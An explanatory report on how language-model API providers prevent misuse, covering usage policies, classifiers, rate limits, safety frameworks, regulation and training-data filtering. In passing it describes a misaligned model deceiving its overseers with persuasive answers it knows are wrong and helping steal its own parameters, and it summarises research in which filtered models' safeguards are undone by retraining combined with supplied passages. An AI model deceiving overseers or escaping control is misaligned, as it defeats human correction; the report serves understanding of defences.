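# How Providers of Language Model APIs Guard Against Misuse

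## What an API gives its users and what counts as misuse

A language model is a program, trained on very large quantities of text, that writes an answer to whatever text it receives. The most capable models run in data centres, and most businesses that use them don't have their own copy. They buy access from a provider, the company that offers the model and sets the terms of its use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest providers. Customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's computers or a cloud partner's, and an answer comes back, often within seconds. A customer who builds a product on the API is a developer, and the people who use that product are its end users.

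A few API users want help with fraud, malicious software or weapons. Providers try to stop them with safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit misuse. These include published lists of forbidden uses and automated systems that check requests before the model answers them. Employees back up the automated systems by investigating accounts and closing them.

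### One request, from the end user and back

Suppose a student types a question into a tutoring app that uses a model through OpenAI's API. The app's developer has the first chance to check for misuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further. It also suggests limiting how much a user can type, or replacing the text box with a drop-down menu where the product allows it. The developer can also run the question through a moderation filter, such as the free one OpenAI provides.

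The app then sends the question to the provider with an API key, a secret string that identifies only the developer, who is the provider's customer. To let the provider tell students apart, the developer can attach a safety identifier, which is a stable, anonymised code for each end user, typically a scrambled form of their e-mail address. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the developer.

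When a request arrives, the provider first confirms that the key is valid and that the account has not used up its rate limit, a ceiling on requests or text per minute. A classifier, an automated system that judges whether a text falls in a forbidden category, may then score the request for risk. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such scoring for GPT-5, aimed at suspicious requests about biology and chemistry. The model may also decline the request because it was trained to. If it does answer, the provider can check the answer before releasing it. If OpenAI already suspects a user, it may withhold the answer while it runs further checks, and the user sees none of it if the request fails them. When a developer uses the model through a cloud company, that company can add its own filter. Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, which apply to OpenAI models on its Azure service, cover both prompts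 and answers, and a blocked request returns an error that names the category.

The answer then passes back through the app, whose maker can filter it again or have a person read it before the user sees it. The provider keeps a record, so it can continue checking after the answer is delivered. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on models in use, reports that OpenAI keeps this record for 30 days by default. If a customer's traffic repeatedly scores as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and e-mails the customer a warning. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI stops the customer's access to the model.

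The developer may have the student's name and payment details but sees only the traffic from its own product. The provider sees traffic from thousands of products but often cannot tell who is typing or why.

### Misuse, accidents and disobedient models

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm or break the provider's rules. Intent distinguishes it from accidents and misalignment, two other ways a model can do damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example of all three. A hacker who gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure is misusing it. An AI agent running a power grid causes an accident if it overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A model that gives its human overseers confident, persuasive answers it knows to be wrong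 is misaligned, because it knowingly acts against what its makers intended.

Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, deals with most accidents, but to guard against misuse, the provider has to assume that an opponent will look for a way around every measure. Shah and colleagues warn that real cases can mix the types, for example when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own parameters.

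OpenAI's API uses separate error codes for suspected misuse by a customer and for possible mistakes by an agent that could harm the customer. It returns "cyber_policy" when a customer's traffic looks like suspicious hacking, as OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains. The code "misalignment_policy_violation" means that an agent may have misread its instructions, for instance before moving sensitive data or making a destructive change. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare what the agent did with what they had asked for.

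Aligning a model can make misuse worse, because a model that faithfully carries out its user's wishes will also carry out harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle.

A user's intent is also hard to infer from a dual-use request, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in software may want to repair it or to break in, and the wording may be identical in both cases. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a second level of dual use, in which even a system built only for good purposes can be modified to serve bad ones. He also doubts that a company can solve the problem by choosing which technical information to publish, because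 "how to" knowledge leaves people either unable to use the technology at all or able to use it for anything.

A provider therefore also considers its model's uplift, which is the help the model gives a malicious person beyond what they could get from other sources. A model that repeats a page from a public textbook gives no uplift, even if the page is alarming. To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the usual tools, such as a web search, and compare how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that productivity researchers use the word more loosely, for any gain in human performance, and recommends that each study state which people it tested and what it compared them with.

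Results for biology have changed as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the studies with human participants. In 2024, a randomised exercise with 15 teams found no significant advantage over the web alone, and OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students found at most a mild one. A later trial measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for its smaller Sonnet 4. In a 2026 study of 57 novices working on computer-based tasks, access to models of that generation multiplied accuracy by 4.16. Early laboratory experiments gave weaker results. One with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten showed a trend in the AI group's favour but was too small to be conclusive. The novice study is the strongest sign that models help beginners, but answering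 questions correctly does not show that someone could make a pathogen in a laboratory. The models in all these studies are also older than those on sale in late 2026.

Companies use uplift to set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards. The definitions of these thresholds can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for setting its thresholds at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material.

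A single ratio would leave out much of how a model can help cyberattackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately counts the increase in an attack's chance of success, the increase in the number of attacks a person can launch, and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. A model can do harm by making attacks easier to repeat, even if it makes no single attack more sophisticated.

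### What easy access changes

Sending a model many requests has become very cheap. An old OpenAI application form for developers gave the price of the largest GPT-3 model as roughly $60 per million tokens. (Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word.) In late 2026 the cheapest model on OpenAI's list of flagship models, gpt-6-luna, cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. At that output price, writing a million 100-word messages cost about $70.

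Getting an account is also easy. In September 2025, customers needed to spend only $5 to reach the first paid level of OpenAI's API (Willison, 2025). That month OpenAI raised the level's GPT-5 limit from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, according to the forum post *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*. A program running at the new limit all day would use 720 million tokens, although OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each customer. OpenAI still moves customers to higher levels automatically as their total purchases grow.

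Misuse is also harder to detect when a developer sits between the provider and the end users. OpenAI applies its rate limits to the developer's organisation and project, so a thousand students using one tutoring app share a single allowance, and one of them can misuse the model heavily without standing out in the total. OpenAI advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user. If a developer doesn't send safety identifiers, which tell its users apart, OpenAI may respond to one user's suspicious hacking requests by suspending the whole organisation's access to that model.

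An API keeps the model under the provider's control. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because customers can use the model without getting the information needed to copy or alter it. The provider can require a log-in, record what customers do, forbid some purposes, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. It can do these things after release, when it knows more. A company that publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, gives up most of that control. Shevlane's example of a failed compromise is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about its offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

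This control has limits. Ansari examined twenty ways of governing models in use and found that fifteen already use commercial technology, including request logging, output filters and rate limits. But he judged them ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill.

### From a private beta to open sign-up

OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta for selected customers, with models from the GPT-3 family. A year earlier, it had publicly worried that people would use GPT-2, the predecessor, for disinformation, and it thought such misuse was hard to prevent once a model was open source. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to the new models in its launch announcement: revenue would pay for research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse more easily if it could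 still adjust access. By September, it had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

Developers in the GPT-3 beta could experiment with the API but needed OpenAI's permission to launch an application. Packt's *Going live*, a chapter of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, explains that OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including colleagues. OpenAI might revoke the key of anyone who launched without approval. In its review, OpenAI asked who the end users were, how risky and how open-ended the application was, and how the developer planned to address misuse. Open-endedness mattered most when an application let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. OpenAI also asked for a video of the product handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. It typically replied within two business days and set a quota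 on how much text the product could use.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day with GPT‑3. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that it still reviewed every application and required measures such as rate limits, user verification or human review before launch. It had also built a filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and set it to err on the side of caution.

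The limits of reviewing products in advance showed within weeks. The Utah startup Latitude, which made the text adventure game AI Dungeon, was one of OpenAI's showcase customers. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that a new OpenAI monitoring system had found players prompting the game to generate stories of sexual encounters involving children, and that OpenAI told Latitude to act at once. Latitude, which had been exempt from the content filters OpenAI required most customers to use, rushed out its own filter, which players said flagged phrases like "8-year-old laptop".

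The companies give different accounts of how this began. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it noticed the stories itself and approached OpenAI. It also admits that some of the players it banned had not written the offending text. Latitude had further trained the model on material that contained unsafe content, and it says that OpenAI's underlying model contained such content too, so the game sometimes produced these scenes unprompted. Some of what Latitude punished as misuse was therefore an accident under the definitions above. A record of the finished story could show a violation without showing whether the player or the model wrote it.

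On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) ended its API waitlist, which it said its progress on safeguards had made possible. Developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately, but OpenAI still reviewed applications before they launched. The same announcement listed forbidden content, including hate, harassment, political campaigning, spam and malware. OpenAI said it banned adult content because its systems could not yet reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material.

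Four months later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors attempting to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI's early risk assessments had focused on influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to spread misleading political content. Actual misuse took many other forms, some unforeseen and some more common than expected, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

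As an early safeguard, OpenAI capped the length of the model's answers because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies, and OpenAI began to think that short posts amplifying misleading content written elsewhere might be the greater danger. Yet OpenAI currently tells developers that limiting output reduces the chance of misuse.

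These lessons come from the company's own account. The company did not break down the hundreds of actors, give a total to compare them with, or estimate how many it had missed. The lessons are therefore good evidence that the first forecasts were too narrow, but they cannot show how common misuse was.

In June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller providers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*, a set of non-binding recommendations. It recommends that providers prohibit misuse in their terms and enforce the prohibition with systems such as rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. It also urges companies to disclose what they learn about misuse, and it covers unintentional harm under a separate heading. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support.

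OpenAI soon dropped one of the listed measures. In March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers, it stopped requiring its staff to review their products before launch. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* attributes the change to better automated monitoring of traffic, which OpenAI then relied on to catch misuse.

### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

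Before anyone sends a request, the provider writes a usage policy that defines what customers may do and trains the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. It first checks customers at the account level, where it may ask for proof of identity and may reserve the model's riskiest abilities for vetted users, an arrangement called trusted access. The provider applies rate limits and classifiers to each request as it arrives. The model's training takes effect as it writes, and a classifier may check the answer before it reaches the user. Afterwards the provider monitors accounts over days or weeks for patterns that no single message reveals, and it can warn, restrict or ban the people responsible. Shah and colleagues call the combination of trained behaviour and outside controls defence in depth, meaning that a request that gets past one layer still has to get past the others.

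## Usage policies, capability thresholds and legal duties

How strict these layers are for a particular model depends on the provider's usage policy, the capability thresholds in its safety framework, and the law. In the United States, most of the legal duties concern what a company must publish.

### What customers agree not to do

Customers accept the usage policy when they sign up, and the provider can cut them off for breaking it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ban much the same things. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit work on weapons, malicious hacking, fraud, the sexual exploitation of children and attempts to get around the company's safeguards. Under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024, Google may make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes. Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025 forbids breaking into other people's systems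 but allows customers to search a system for security flaws if its owner has agreed.

The policies also set rules for how developers build their products. OpenAI doesn't let them automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic wants a qualified professional to check legal or medical advice before a consumer sees it, and the consumer to know that an AI helped write it. Google's terms for its Gemini API bar apps aimed at people under 18. Many of these rules guard more against a model's mistakes than against malicious users.

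Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists five dimensions of harm that the company's Safeguards team considers when drafting its rules: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. A romance scam written with Claude, for example, would do economic harm through the victim's lost savings and psychological harm through the betrayal. The team uses the dimensions to structure its thinking, not to calculate a score, and also weighs how likely a misuse is and how many people it could affect.

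The company then puts the draft rules through what it calls policy vulnerability testing. Outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern, and testers give Claude difficult prompts on those subjects to check whether the policy deals adequately with its answers. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. In response, it added a banner to its own website, Claude.ai, that sent users to a reliable source. People using Claude through another company's app would not have seen the banner, so this kind of fix does little for the API.

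Testing before a launch can also reveal new ways to misuse a product. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before releasing it, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. However, Anthropic chose these examples itself and does not say how often testing has changed a rule.

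### From a measured ability to a required safeguard

A ban on using a model for weapons work needs little enforcement if the model can't provide useful help with it. Companies therefore measure what a model can do before release to decide whether it needs their most expensive safeguards.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside the company to see how close it is to each "Critical Capability Level", Google's name for a threshold of severe risk. They set an alert to go off before a model reaches the level. If it goes off, they analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards and then attacking them to see whether they hold. A model that has reached the level also needs a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.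 An internal governance body must accept that argument before the release.

A model reaches Google's threshold for hacking if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Among misuse risks, only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have a lower threshold.

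Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has two thresholds for misuse, both about chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation, limit exemptions to trusted users, and continue looking for jailbreaks through red-teaming and paid bug reports.

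The policy's other two thresholds concern sabotage by misaligned AI and the automation of research. The policy has no threshold for hacking, although Anthropic tests how much its models help people carry out cyberattacks and forbids malicious hacking in its Usage Policy. The same hacking ability could therefore trigger a formal threshold at Google or OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

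### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which qualifies a model for that rating. Under the first, the model must be able to discover and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level for many well-defended critical systems in actual use, with no human involved. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Under the second, the model must be able to devise and carry out new strategies for entire cyberattacks on well-defended targets when given only the overall goal.

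The exploit and attack conditions describe different abilities. A model could meet the exploit condition by writing exploits for dozens of systems, even if it never used one. Another might meet the attack condition without discovering any software flaws, for example by combining stolen passwords with insecure settings in a new way to get into a well-defended network.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet its new security requirements, isolated the test environments, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

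The evidence that followed came from benchmarks and human experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

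The experts then set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It linked several previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from all of this that Astra met the threshold.

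OpenAI did not name the condition that Astra had met, but its summary closely follows the exploit condition. The published evidence matches that condition less closely than the announcement suggests. The condition covers all levels of severity and "many" critical systems, while the published examples come from one browser component, one browser and one operating system. The condition also rules out any human intervention, while OpenAI's summary rules out only step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI may well have unpublished results that meet the condition. Judging by the published evidence, it gave the rating somewhat before the literal conditions were met, which is safer than giving it too late.

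The published scores are also for Astra with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary customers get a more restricted configuration. A threshold has to be assessed with fewer restrictions to measure what a successful jailbreak could release, but the resulting rating doesn't describe what a typical API customer can get Astra to do.

OpenAI could still release Astra under this rating, but had to guard against malicious users and against Astra itself taking harmful actions without permission. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, trained the model to refuse more requests, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra applies stricter limits to users the company has flagged as high-risk. OpenAI released Astra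 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered the rating from a company briefing, so the press coverage is not an independent check on OpenAI's judgement.

### Companies that set and mark their own test

OpenAI wrote the conditions for its Critical threshold, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Google and Anthropic have the same control over their own frameworks, and all three companies can change their rules.

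Anthropic has changed its policy most visibly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the original version, of September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, withdrew that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit to following those recommendations if others don't.

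Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic still promises to delay if necessary in two situations involving models able to automate AI research: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

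Google makes a related allowance. When judging whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because one more such model adds little risk. That is often true of a single release, but if the whole industry follows this rule, two companies can each cite the other's weak safeguards and both go ahead. Protection is then weakest when competitors are least careful. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, must both approve any decision to proceed in which this reasoning plays a major part.

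A revision can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. One of those gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Another redefined the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic said the new definition would match the real threat better. Companies need to be able to correct their thresholds because early guesses can be far off, as OpenAI's first forecasts of misuse were in the last section. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, found provisions for updating the policy at twelve companies and conditions for halting development at only eight.

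Measuring a model's capabilities also involves judgement. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of revisions that some of its tests in the policy's first year left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Omitting these techniques can make a model look less capable than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of its research thresholds had required more subjective assessments than it would like.

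Vague wording leaves more room for judgment. OpenAI's conditions at least name things an outsider could look for, such as working exploits for hardened systems. Google's threshold depends on what counts as "sufficient" help and "severe" harm, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same test results. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower thresholds but calls the governance section thin and finds limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

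About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures. This review does not assess whether the company's models are safe. Anthropic must also get an external review of a risk report's substance if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

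The Astra case is some evidence that these frameworks can affect what a company does. OpenAI applied its highest rating to its own flagship product, announced its suspicion before confirming it, and accepted delays and unhappy customers. But this is one case, and nobody outside OpenAI could have overruled the company if it had decided otherwise.

### What the law requires and what it only invites

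Law could supply that outside power, and the European Union comes closest to doing so. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A company cannot meet the duty to reduce risks just by publishing a document.

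The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance what level of risk they will accept, and having adequate safeguards in place before release. The risks they must consider include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies still do most of the risk measurement themselves, but a regulator can question their results.

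Ansari points out that regulators count only the computation used to train a model towards the threshold. A developer can therefore get better performance from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try many times when it answers requests, without getting closer to the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires AI companies to publish information. It applies in full to those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so most fraud and hacking fall far below the threshold.

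SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published, but does not prescribe particular safeguards. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. The company can still lower its own standard, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses a looser definition of catastrophic risk, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise made in the scaling policy.

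New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to cooperate with the federal government. It orders a classified test of models' hacking abilities and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licence or approval requirement. It addresses misuse by directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

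The NSA's threshold is the only one specific to hacking described here that no AI company wrote, but the public cannot read it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met their 1 August deadline for the voluntary arrangements but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they had still not published the framework on 10 September. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's.

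Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The state laws may not last in their present form. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a December 2025 order sought to counter state regulation of AI. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, but Congress can override one. Pillsbury, another law firm, described a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse.

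### One request under all three kinds of rule

Suppose a customer asks through the API for code that exploits a publicly documented flaw in a common web server, and says it is for testing the company's own machines. The usage policies allow this if the claim is true and forbid it if the customer plans to attack someone else's server, but the code is the same in both cases. The provider could safely explain the flaw and how to repair it. Before handing over a working exploit, it would need some evidence of permission, which the request doesn't contain.

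The request meets neither of OpenAI's Critical conditions, because the flaw is already known and a person has chosen the target. The model's rating still affects the answer, because OpenAI has put tighter restrictions on Astra's cybersecurity work in general. It did so because Astra can reliably write such exploits and can also find new flaws. A customer without special access is more likely to get the explanation than the code, and a customer whose account OpenAI considers high-risk may get even less. Anthropic would have to rely on its Usage Policy and the safeguards that enforce it, since its scaling policy has no threshold for hacking.

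None of the laws specifies how the provider must answer this request. The European duty to reduce risk applies to the model as a whole, and California's reporting duty begins only after a very serious incident. If the customer was lying and breaks into another company's server, federal computer-crime law applies to the customer, whichever model wrote the code.

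## Training a model to refuse or to answer safely

A provider can start enforcing its rules while it is still building the model. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. The provider can keep dangerous material out of that collection. In post-training, the provider teaches the model how to behave, including which requests to decline, and can reward safe answers. Some providers also let customers train a model further, which can undo part of this work.

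### Taking dangerous material out of the training data

A model trained without text about a dangerous subject can reveal less about it when someone gets past the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dual-use biology.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would have taken too much computation, so the researchers began with a word search. They used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology papers, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Even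 with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

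The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed and up to 10,000 training steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted far longer. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also restored none of their dangerous knowledge. The same harmless training quickly disabled circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic.

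Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other. But every combination failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

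This is a serious limit for an API, because many models can search the web or read documents that a customer uploads. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model, so the uplift would probably be small. This is true for simple facts, but a capable model can also explain a paper and adapt its methods to the user's situation. The researchers also see a use for this limit, since a provider could filter a model's training data and then connect the model to a library of dual-use biology only when a vetted user asks.

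Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to score every document for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the model had beaten chance. Anthropic correctly reports this as a 33% reduction, but the unfiltered model's score was already low, and the filtered model kept about two thirds of the margin over chance. The researchers did not test whether further training would restore the lost accuracy.

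They also found that a filter can do well in a trial but badly in use. Of the classifiers they tried, a large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate on specially written test documents. It was too expensive to run on everything, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the filter did badly because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the trial.

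Later work removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a model can still learn from the rest of a page. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, by researchers from Anthropic and Stanford, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It found that filtering tokens removed medical ability more effectively than filtering documents, and that related abilities remained.

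Outsiders know little about how much the large companies filter their pretraining data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for an open-weight model that it had filtered out harmful pretraining data, especially about biosecurity. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies avoid revealing such details because of competition and copyright risks. O'Brien and colleagues found several companies that mentioned filtering, but none that specified what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

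Filtering also suits some kinds of misuse better than others. Making a biological weapon takes rare knowledge, which a company can try to leave out of the training data. Fraud mostly takes fluent writing, which a model also needs for ordinary business e-mail. To limit misuse like fraud, the provider has to influence how the model uses abilities it already has.

### How feedback teaches a model to refuse

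A pretrained model has learned to continue text and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Companies usually teach it to refuse in two steps. They first train it to imitate examples of good answers, including polite refusals. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives high scores to refusals of forbidden requests, the model learns to refuse such requests.

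OpenAI's o1 and o3 models also learned to reason about the written policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a request and has a model reason through to an answer. It discards unsafe answers, removes the policy from the request, and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. The model thereby learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it.

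The company can correct this training when it finds a problem. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team passes harmful outputs to the staff who train Claude, and they may then update the reward model. Refusing more often is not always the right correction, because a flat refusal in a conversation about self-harm could leave a person in distress without help. Anthropic worked on such conversations with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation.

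Refusal training works well when a request is openly malicious. It is less reliable with dual-use requests, because the model has to use the wording alone to choose between full help and none. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show this with a question about which battery, wiring and current would set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Someone planning a fireworks display might need to know, and so might someone building a bomb. OpenAI's o3 model gave a full answer with component specifications when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused in one sentence when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

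### Rewarding the most helpful answer within the rules

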